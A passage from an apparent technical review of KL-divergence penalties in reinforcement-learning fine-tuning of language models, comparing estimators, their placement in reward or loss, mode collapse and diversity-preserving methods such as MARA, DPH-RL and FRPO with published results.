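In RLHF, PPO normally puts the estimate in the reward. It calculates k1 for each response, treats it as a fixed number and subtracts β times that number from the reward. Reinforcement learning multiplies rewards by ∇log π, so this supplies the second term of the gradient formula, E_π[k ∇log π]. The first term is zero for k1, so the gradient is complete. A token is also penalized for large log-ratios later in the response, so the gradient includes its effect on later contexts.

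Putting k3 in the reward is also a mistake, because its average gradient is that of reverse KL minus forward KL. Training therefore lowers reverse KL while raising forward KL. In the earlier example, a policy that sharpened the reference's main peak to 0.97 had a reverse KL of 0.25 and a forward KL of 0.46. The difference is −0.21, so the supposed penalty rewards that loss of variety.

In the four-word example, Policy A writes "kitten" seven times as often as the reference model and "cat" one-seventh as often. A positive weight in the table lowers the probability of the sampled word, and a negative weight raises it.

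| Implementation | Weight on ∇log π | "cat" | "kitten" | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | Zero |
| k2 in the loss | log u | −1.95 | 1.95 | Reverse KL |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − 1/u | −6 | 0.86 | Forward KL |
| k1 in the reward | log u | −1.95 | 1.95 | Reverse KL |
| k3 in the reward | 1/u − 1 + log u | 4.05 | 1.09 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

With k3 in the reward, "cat" gets the largest penalty, although the policy already produces it too rarely. With k3 in the loss, both words move in the right direction but with unequal weights. The weight cannot exceed 1 for an overused word but has no limit for a neglected one. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of this weight is the chi-squared divergence χ²(π_ref‖π), which is 4.11 here and grows quickly as the distributions move apart.

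Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, as long as the samples come from the current policy.

### Samples from an older policy

When responses come from an older policy, π_old, the standard correction is to multiply each one's contribution by an importance weight, w = π(y)/π_old(y), so a response counts more if the current policy is more likely to produce it than π_old was. GRPO applies such weights to the reward part of its objective, but its usual form omits them from the KL part.

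DeepSeek (2025), in the technical report on its V3.2 model, multiplies k3 by the weight for each token. This also repairs the gradient, because w depends on the policy's parameters:

∇(w k3) = w (k3 + 1 − 1/u) ∇log π = w log u ∇log π.

The 1/u terms cancel and leave the reverse KL gradient. The correction works even when the old and current policies are identical, because w then equals 1 but its gradient is not zero. In the example, the weight on "cat" changes from −6 to −1.95. DeepSeek reports that, without the correction, tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference cause noisy updates, which build up and make training unstable. It also says that some fields, such as mathematics, can do better with a weak KL penalty or none.

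Token-level weights still do not correct for the preceding text having come from the older policy. An exact correction multiplies the weights of all tokens in a response, but *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that this product varies too much to be useful for long responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that k2's gradient also becomes biased on old samples, though generally less than the others.

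### What changes in practice

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested k1 and k3 in both positions. Its main experiments trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH data set, with β from 0.05 to 1 and fresh samples for every update.

With k1 in the loss, some Qwen runs became unstable, and Llama runs became unstable at every β except 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed much like training without a penalty, as the algebra predicts. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with k3 in the loss and with k1 in the reward.

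Of the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward gave better results. For Qwen at β = 0.05, accuracy was 6.21 per cent higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.06 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama the gains were 15.94 per cent in mathematics and 3.65 per cent in the sciences. Qwen runs with k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone.

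The paper concludes that developers should use unbiased gradients by default. But it compares the penalties at the same β, where they may differ in strength. Accuracy fell as β rose, and in another experiment that trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best. Models trained with k3 in the loss also had a lower forward KL from the reference and higher entropy. The advantage of k1 in the reward may come partly from a weaker penalty, and testing this would require comparing runs in which the policy moved equally far.

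Liu and colleagues report results that fit this reading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models of two sizes on about 7,300 mathematics problems, with β = 0.5 and fresh samples. The table shows average scores on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
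| No KL penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

In this study, k2, the estimate with the correct gradient, scored slightly below k3 but kept the policy closer to the reference and made training steadier. Both penalties lowered accuracy by far more than the difference between them, which is unsurprising because β was 0.5, ten times the setting Lambert gives as common. The study did not test k1 in the reward.

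The choice of estimate matters more as the policy moves further from the reference, because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal close to it. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and found that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL. They then trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a much larger divergence. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, while k3 reduced it little. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster still.

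Instability can also appear when the estimate covers whole responses. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the three losses on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing from left to right. Training was unstable with k3 and smooth with k2, while k1 did not restrain the policy's drift. The ratio 1/u can be much larger for a whole response than for one token, which may explain why k3 was unstable here but worked well when applied to each token in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

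A penalty seems most useful when the samples are old. *A Comedy of Estimators* trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using responses generated by a version of the model that was many updates behind. Some runs without a penalty became unstable, and adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss at β = 0.005 stabilized them. In a similar test on MATH, k1 in the reward again scored higher.

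Training libraries offer several of these arrangements. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists settings in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL that put k1 in the reward. OpenRLHF has also adopted Liu and colleagues' k2 loss. One option in verl reports the value of k3 but trains with the gradient of k2. To know which divergence a run followed, a reader needs the formula in the paper and also which estimate was used, whether it was in the reward or the loss, and how old samples were treated.

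## Does reverse KL make a model settle on one kind of answer?

Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, and researchers often cite this to explain why a model's answers become less varied after reinforcement learning. The term describes how a model fits a fixed target that it can't match exactly. In fine-tuning, the KL penalty also helps define the target, so a model's answers can lack variety because the target itself is narrow or because the model fits a broad target poorly.

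### A target with two peaks

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can represent only a single normal distribution. The model can't match the target exactly, so the best fit depends on how the divergence weights errors.

Forward KL is lowest for a broad curve centred on 0, which covers both peaks but also puts probability on the nearly empty region between them. Reverse KL is lowest for a narrow curve on one of the peaks.

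| Fitted curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, over both peaks | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow, on one peak | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Missing one of two well-separated peaks adds only log 2 (0.69 nats) to reverse KL, no matter how far away the missed peak is. The forward KL of a narrow curve that covers only one peak grows with the square of the distance between the peaks.

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the model matches the target exactly, so a model that can match it has the same best fit under either. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) replaced the normal curve with a model that had an adjustable probability for every outcome. Training with either divergence then recovered both peaks. The textbook result, in which reverse KL settles on one peak, therefore occurs only when the model cannot match a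 fixed target or training does not reach it.

### The target behind a reverse KL penalty

Dividing the usual objective by β and collecting terms gives

E[r]/β − KL(π‖π_ref) = log Z − KL(π‖π*), where π* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z.

The normalising constant Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising reward with a reverse KL penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL to π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior. Because the training minimises reverse KL, mode-seeking could occur, but GX-Chen and colleagues argue that π* itself is often so narrow that how closely the policy fits it does not matter.

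Their argument uses the odds of two answers under π*, in which Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β].

If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, a perfectly trained policy favours the better one by 1.1 to 1 at β = 1, 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.05 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the odds exceed 10⁴³ to 1, so the policy would give practically only the better answer.

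*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But its proof shows only that every answer keeps some probability, which is true even when one answer is 10⁴³ times as likely as another.

When the higher-reward answer is less likely under the reference, β determines which answer is more likely under π*. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which two answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.75, and the reference favours the second by 6.7 to 1. The two are equally likely under π* when β = 0.25/log 6.7, or about 0.13. The second answer is more likely at larger values of β, and the first at smaller values.

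With verifiable rewards, all correct answers usually earn the same reward. The exponential is then 1, so the odds between any two correct answers are the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, which each earn a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0.

| Distribution | A | B | Wrong | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 15 |
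| Target at β = 1 | 0.526 | 0.035 | 0.439 | 15 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.937 | 0.062 | 0.0001 | 15 |

B becomes three times as likely as before, but A remains 15 times as likely as B. Other f-divergences also preserve these odds, because the ratio of an answer's tuned probability to its reference probability depends only on its reward. An entropy bonus with weight η changes the odds by raising the reference odds to the power β/(β + η), so with η = β the 15 becomes 3.9. The bonus also makes the probabilities of wrong answers more equal.

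GX-Chen and colleagues count the equal-reward case as collapse because they call a target multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By a weaker standard this isn't collapse, since the correct answers have the same probabilities relative to each other as they did before training.

### A forward KL penalty has a moving target

Switching to a forward KL penalty does not turn training into a forward KL fit. The objective becomes E[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π), in which the penalty favours covering the reference model's answers, but not necessarily the high-reward ones. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, this objective does not have the gradient of KL(h‖π) for any fixed distribution h. With a convenient choice of scale, matching the gradients would require

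h(y) = π_ref(y) + π(y)(r(y) − r̄)/β,

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. This h changes whenever the policy does. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, it starts at (0.30, 0.45, 0.25) and ends at the optimum, (0.27, 0.25, 0.48).

Fitting a model to π* with forward KL would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*, which are hard to obtain. Generating many responses and fine-tuning on those with high rewards approximates this.

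The forward KL penalty has a less extreme optimum than the reverse KL penalty. For two equally likely answers with rewards 0.1 apart, its optimum at β = 0.001 favours the better answer by about 200 to 1. That is still 99.5 per cent of the probability, so a weak penalty in either direction leaves one dominant answer.

### Changing the reward to widen the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts rewards until all good answers are equally likely under the target. For each batch of responses, it works as follows:

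1. Set a threshold for a good response, either a fixed reward or an upper percentile of the batch.
2. Among the good responses, choose the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

In the example with answers A and B at β = 0.1, A is the anchor. B's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × log 15 = 1.27, and the target then gives A and B each a probability of almost exactly one half.

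The first test asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, to choose 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded any correctly formatted answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model also favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and were just as accurate. MARA worked with both directions of KL.

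The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model. The training used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, with MARA added. A different reward model then scored ten responses to each test prompt.

| Training | Reward on test prompts | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
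| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA increased the variety of wording, but variety of meaning, measured by distances between embeddings, stayed below that of the untrained model. The number of distinct kinds of answer has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a clear gain on that measure. MARA makes individual responses equally likely, so an idea that can be worded in a thousand ways still gets far more probability than one with ten wordings. It also gives extra reward to any good response that is improbable under the reference model, even if the response is improbable only because it is long.

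In drug design, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established method for training models that generate molecules as text. With 10,000 reward evaluations, the number of unique high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on a harder one. Structural diversity hardly changed. The gain on the harder task reversed when the setting that weighs reward against the original model was doubled, with MARA finding 5,353 molecules and REINVENT alone finding 5,544.

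### Can reward alone cause collapse?

The target does not fully explain the experiment with 1 and 2. Because the rewards were equal, the policy should have kept the reference model's odds for the two numbers, but some runs settled on 2, the less likely one. Something during training must have pushed the policy away from its target.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the reward term itself. They consider a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, which a softmax function turns into probabilities, and they follow the gradient of expected reward in very small steps. The log-odds of outcomes i and j then change at the rate

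p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. If both outcomes are correct, a is the same for both, and the more likely one pulls ahead.

Without a penalty, the odds of A to B in the example grow from 15 to about 60 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 10 per cent, and to about 200 by the time they have fallen to 1 per cent. This drift towards A slows as wrong answers disappear, because a shrinks towards zero. In real training, random sampling could put either answer ahead early, which may be why some runs settled on 2.

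Every mixture of equally rewarded answers has the same expected reward, so maximising expected reward does not favour any one mixture. The collapse comes from following an ordinary gradient through the softmax. A natural gradient, which measures steps by how much the distribution changes, removes the factor p, so equally rewarded answers keep their odds. The equation from Sinha and colleagues therefore does not support their claim that collapse is an unavoidable consequence of maximising expected reward. They also say that the result holds with a KL penalty, but the equation contains no KL term. With a reverse KL penalty, π* is still the only optimum, and the penalty pulls the odds back towards 15, though slowly when β is small and not at all in recipes that set β to zero.

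Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome. Suppose that, in a group of 16 responses, 12 reach answer A, 2 reach B and 2 are wrong. A's reward becomes 1/0.75 = 1.33 and B's becomes 1/0.125 = 8. A lower limit on the frequency keeps the rewards for rare outcomes from growing too large. Under ideal conditions, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This preserves variety, but it can also preserve poor answers. For example, a thousand outcomes with a reward of 0.01 each would together get ten times the probability of a single outcome with a reward of 1.

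Sinha and colleagues tested the method, with a KL penalty, on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems whose valid answers are all known. The table shows the percentage of those answers that the trained model produced.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These large gains in variety came without changing the divergence. The causal-graph score comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and frequency limit, and the others scored between 17.6 and 42.2. The method also needs a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome, which is much harder for essays than for graphs.

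The molecule results are harder to trust because the baseline, REINVENT, seems to have been unusually weak. On the harder task, Sinha and colleagues report that REINVENT found one high-scoring molecule in 5,000 evaluations, while their method found 1,478. In GX-Chen and colleagues' earlier tests, REINVENT needed only 1,427 evaluations to find its first 100 high-scoring molecules.

### Fitting a fixed target

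A more direct test of the mode-seeking label is to keep the target fixed and change only the divergence. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called f-DPG. It samples responses from the policy π and gives each one the reward −f′(π/p), where p is the target. For reverse KL, the reward is log(p/π) minus a constant, which is very negative for responses the policy produces far too often. For forward KL, it is p/π, which can be very large for responses the policy produces too rarely.

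The experiments mainly used GPT-2, whose smallest version has 117 million parameters. When the target favoured positive sentiment, with β = 0.1, training with reverse KL produced the most positive text and the lowest entropy. It reduced reverse KL from the target but not forward KL, total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence. These results match the textbook description of reverse KL. The divergences ranked the same in larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

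Forward KL did not reliably cover the target. In tests that required a particular word, it did worse than the other divergences even when scored by forward KL. The researchers attribute this to noise from occasional very large rewards. Jensen-Shannon gave the best overall balance between alignment and variety.

Go and colleagues also tested a target taken from a model with the same architecture as the policy, so the policy could represent it exactly. Under reverse KL, the policy's entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered as the policy spread to the rest of the target. A developer who stopped such a run early would see mode collapse, even though the optimal policy gives varied answers.

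A later method from some of the same researchers suggests that how a model is fitted to its target also matters for reasoning. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) define the target by removing incorrect answers from the original model's distribution and keeping the relative probabilities of the correct ones. As β shrinks, training with a reverse KL penalty and equal rewards for correct answers approaches the same target. They fit the model to this target with α-divergences and report better coverage than all earlier methods on a benchmark of theorem proving in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, as does the paper on DPH-RL, another recent method.

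*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to preference pairs. The target gives the preferred response probability 1 − ε and the rejected one ε, where ε is small. The policy's corresponding probability for the preferred response is the σ term in the DPO loss. Forward KL between the two gives DPO as ε goes to zero, while reverse KL gives EXO, an existing method. (*f-PO* uses the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round.) DPO therefore involves both directions, since a reverse KL penalty defines its optimal policy and a forward KL loss fits the preference labels.

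They trained Pythia-2.8B on two data sets and used GPT-4 to compare the model's responses with those people had preferred. On the dialogue data, the best α-divergence had α = 0.1, which is close to reverse KL.

| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (forward KL) | 37.0% | 30.5% |
| EXO (reverse KL) | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| f-PO | 56.0% | 61.5% |

The study did not measure how varied the models' answers were, so it cannot show whether the winning methods reduced that variety. Every divergence in the family has the same optimum for any single pair, so the differences in results probably come from how much weight each loss gives to easy, difficult and conflicting pairs.

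Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL and propose distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO) as an approximation to forward KL. For each group of eight responses, DMPO computes target shares proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. It then computes the policy's shares from each response's average log-probability per token, and adds the mean squared difference between the two sets to the GRPO loss.

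The method uses squared error rather than forward KL, and averaging log-probabilities over tokens changes what it matches. Suppose two 400-token responses have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.5 per token. Their shares differ by a factor of only 1.2, while their actual probabilities differ by a factor of e⁸⁰. Matching the shares therefore does not make the policy produce responses in proportion to exp(r/α), contrary to what Li and colleagues claim.

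DMPO did improve performance. On text versions of hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, its average solution quality was 43.9 per cent of a reference solver's, against 40.1 for GRPO. On visual versions, DMPO scored 43.1 and GRPO 38.4, and average accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 42.5 to 44.5 per cent. But on the visual problems the matching term alone scored 38.5, about the same as GRPO, and a Jensen-Shannon version scored 38.6. Entropy was also lower under DMPO than under GRPO. These results support combining the two losses, but they are weak evidence that reverse KL caused the original problem or that DMPO covers more kinds of answer.

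### When the label applies

Go and colleagues' sentiment test is the clearest case of mode-seeking in these experiments, because the target stayed fixed while the divergence changed. If a policy trained with a reverse KL penalty settles on one kind of answer, the odds formula can help separate the possible causes. A developer can take two answers, multiply their odds under the reference model by exp(reward gap/β), and compare the result with their odds under the trained policy.

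If the policy matches the formula's prediction, it has reached its target, and a closer fit would not make its answers more varied. For that, the developer would have to change the reward, β, the reference model or the form of the penalty. If the policy favours one answer more strongly than the formula predicts, training has narrowed it beyond the target. Possible causes include mode-seeking, sampling noise and the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe. When β is zero, the formula gives no prediction, and the reverse KL penalty cannot be the cause of any narrowing because it is absent.

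## Which penalties preserve variety and earlier skills?

Reinforcement learning often makes a model better at solving a problem on the first attempt but no better, or even worse, at solving it within many attempts. Researchers measure success over many attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline to the reverse KL penalty and to recipes that have no penalty at all. It proposes DPH-RL (Diversity-Preserving Hybrid Reinforcement Learning), which uses forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead.

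### How DPH-RL works

Before training, the reference model answers every training prompt eight times. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts with at least six correct answers count as near-perfect, and the other prompts become exploration prompts. The reference model then answers each near-perfect prompt once more, and only the prompts it answers correctly stay in the near-perfect set.

The method uses ordinary reward-based training with no penalty on exploration prompts, and only a divergence computed on stored reference answers, with no reward, on near-perfect prompts. With forward KL, the loss for a stored answer y is −log π(y) plus a constant, so training on the near-perfect prompts is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier successful answers.

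Forward KL raises a stored answer's log-probability with the same force however likely the answer already is. Under Jensen-Shannon, the force is ½u log[(1 + u)/(2u)], where u is again the policy's probability divided by the reference's. This force is zero at u = 1, peaks at about 0.12 near u = 0.3 and fades as the policy forgets the answer. It is negative above u = 1, so Jensen-Shannon pushes a stored answer back toward its original probability, while forward KL keeps pushing it higher. The weaker force may be why the Jensen-Shannon version could use a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.01 for forward KL.

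Li and colleagues trained Llama on Bird, a benchmark of database questions that the model answers by writing SQL queries. They then tested it on Bird, on Spider, a second SQL benchmark, and on six sets of mathematics problems. A greedy answer takes the most likely token at every step. The mathematics column averages scores with 8 to 64 attempts allowed per problem.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
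|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, all three penalties recovered part of the lost pass@16, and their scores were within a point of each other. That gap is too small to rank them, because the researchers ran each method three times and reported the run with the best Bird pass@16. The penalties differed more on material the model did not train on. Reverse KL did no better than GRPO on Spider at pass@16 and did worse than GRPO in mathematics, where both versions of DPH-RL stayed near the model's original score.

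Training on mathematics gave a similar ranking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 65.4 over seven test sets before training, again with many attempts per problem. It reached 67.7 with GRPO, 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen-Shannon. Llama's average started at 55.1 and fell with every method, to 49.6 with reverse KL but only to 54.4 with forward KL.

### Divergence or rehearsal?

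The methods in these comparisons differ in more than the divergence. The reverse KL run applied its penalty to newly generated answers on all prompts. DPH-RL applies its penalty to stored correct answers, and only on prompts the model had mastered, with no penalty on the harder prompts. Li and colleagues describe the forward KL version as a form of experience replay, an old technique that mixes past successes into later training.

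The reverse KL baseline may not follow the gradient of reverse KL either. It uses the standard GRPO implementation, which normally puts the k3 estimator in the loss, and the gradient of k3 at each token is that of forward KL.

Li and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison using α-divergences on stored answers, with the same weight as forward KL. An α of 0.2 is close to reverse KL, and an α of 1 is forward KL.

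| Penalty on stored answers | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| α = 0.8 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

In mathematics, the divergence closest to reverse KL scores 57.9, which closes three quarters of the gap between the reverse KL baseline and forward KL. Most of that gap therefore seems to come from how DPH-RL uses its data. On Spider, by contrast, stored answers bring no gain at α = 0.2, and the score rises steadily as the divergence approaches forward KL. A larger α also pulls the policy harder toward answers it has almost forgotten, so this rise is not purely an effect of the divergence's direction.

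None of the stored answers concerned mathematics, so rehearsal can't have refreshed those skills directly. It probably limited how much the model changed overall.

The amount of rehearsal also matters a lot. In one ablation of the Jensen-Shannon version, Li and colleagues used all 8,958 prompts for both exploration and rehearsal. Pass@16 rose from 72.4 to 76.6 on Bird, above the untrained model, and from 84.1 to 90.3 on Spider. The greedy score on Bird fell from 62.8 to 57.4, below plain GRPO. Both runs used the same divergence, yet the change in pass@16 was several times larger than any difference between the three penalties on Bird. Li and colleagues advise against this setting because it rehearses a single lucky answer on prompts the model rarely solves. They recommend rehearsing only the prompts the model answers correctly eight times out of eight, and keeping all eight answers. That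 left 692 prompts and gave a pass@16 of 73.5 on Bird and 87.2 on Spider.

Penalty strength had a comparable effect. Raising the Jensen-Shannon weight from 0.01 to 0.2 lifted pass@16 on Bird from 68.1 to 72.4.

In a smaller experiment that measured variety more directly, the researchers built a model that wrote SQL solutions in five styles and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most answers used the same style, while forward KL preserved several. The odds formula used by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that the reverse KL target would have kept the styles' original proportions if they were equally accurate. In that case, the loss of variety would have come from training dynamics or a weak penalty, not the target.

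### Measuring variety separately from accuracy

Pass@k is an indirect measure of variety because it also rises with accuracy. So does distinct@k, the expected number of different correct solutions among k answers. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, propose pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the probability that two correct answers to the same prompt are different solutions:

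PCMD = 1 − Σ q²,

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers.

Suppose a model is correct 30 per cent of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions. After training, it is correct 90 per cent of the time, but nine in ten of its correct answers are the same solution. Pass@8 rises from 0.94 to almost 1, and distinct@8 rises from 1.46 to 1.53. Of the three measures, only PCMD reflects the loss of variety, falling from 0.5 to 0.18.

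To measure variety, a program has to decide when two solutions differ. The researchers built a benchmark, ModeBench, that uses the same check to grade an answer and to identify its solution, so rewording an answer does not count as variety. Its tasks include graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and meal planning. PCMD is undefined when a model gives fewer than two correct answers to a prompt, so two models' averages can cover different prompts.

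Reinforcement learning lowered PCMD in 14 of 15 comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B, across three training objectives and five kinds of task. On the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way, and the number fell to as few as 22 after training. Highly capable models also tend to repeat a few answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 hard graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average.

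d'Aliberti and colleagues then tested rehearsal without DPH-RL's other changes. Their method stores one correct answer for every solution found during training and rehearses all of them equally. If p(m) is the model's probability for solution m and the store holds k solutions, the idealised loss is

−(1/k) Σ log p(m) = −log P + log k + KL(uniform‖p among stored solutions),

where P is the total probability of the stored solutions. The loss therefore contains a forward KL, but its first distribution is uniform over the solutions found so far, whereas DPH-RL uses the reference model's own proportions.

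Adding this loss raised average pass@8 and PCMD across the five tasks at three model sizes. A further test kept the stored answers, the loss and the direction of KL the same, but rehearsed each solution in proportion to how often the model had found it instead of rehearsing all solutions equally. Equal rehearsal produced about 0.6 more solutions per prompt in graph colouring and a pass@8 that was 6.6 percentage points higher, so the choice of target made a clear difference.

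The researchers also compared replay with a KL penalty to the initial model at a range of strengths, using Qwen2.5-0.5B. Averaged over three tasks, replay gave higher accuracy at the same PCMD. The penalty did better on Python and meal planning, where the initial model was already varied. A penalty to a reference model can preserve only the variety already in that model, while replay is limited to what training has found.

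### When the answers are fresh

The ablation in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compared forward and reverse KL on answers the policy had just written. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the k3 estimate, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six mathematics benchmarks. Its average was 52.4, compared with 47.8 for forward KL. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

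The source of the samples may also explain why this result differs from DPH-RL's. Forward KL is meant to penalise the loss of answers that the reference would give. If the policy has stopped writing such an answer, a penalty computed on the policy's own samples will rarely detect the loss, while one computed on a stored copy of the answer will detect it every time. The ablation's result also depends on how the penalty is implemented. The k3 estimate is never negative, so as a penalty it always pushes the policy in the same direction. The researchers tried to correct for this by subtracting an estimated average, but this lowered the reverse KL score to 47.9, a drop about as large as the gap between forward and reverse KL.

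Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, compared the same options on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 25.8 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, forward KL | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| SAGE, reverse KL to an altered reference | 28.4 | 72.9 |

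Forward KL gained 1.3 points at pass@256 with no measurable loss at pass@1. This fits the idea that forward KL covers more solutions, but the effect is small. On AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, the gain is fewer than two problems.

SAGE keeps reverse KL but changes the reference. It multiplies π_ref by a positive function q, which makes the target proportional to q π_ref exp(r/β). Adding β log q to the reward gives the same target, so SAGE belongs with the reward adjustments of GX-Chen and colleagues rather than with new divergences. In the best version, q exceeds 1 at positions where the next token is very uncertain, which favours answers that pass through those positions. Lee and colleagues also report gains from adding SAGE to two other training algorithms. But those baselines had no KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the altered reference from that of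 the penalty.

### Dropping the penalty

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, removing the penalty raised the reward during training but lowered both test scores, a sign of overfitting. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found larger differences after training three Qwen3 models on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Its method, FRPO, penalises each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, and applies the penalty after GRPO has normalised the rewards. The table shows pass@16 averaged over the six benchmarks.

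| Model | Before training | No KL | KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The 4B model scored nine points lower without the penalty. The 30B model did better without a penalty than with the usual one, but FRPO did much better than both. A fourth arrangement, which subtracted KL from the reward before normalisation, collapsed at every model size. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group. When all answers in a group are correct, the spread comes only from the KL terms, and the division scales them up to the size of a normal reward signal, however small β is.

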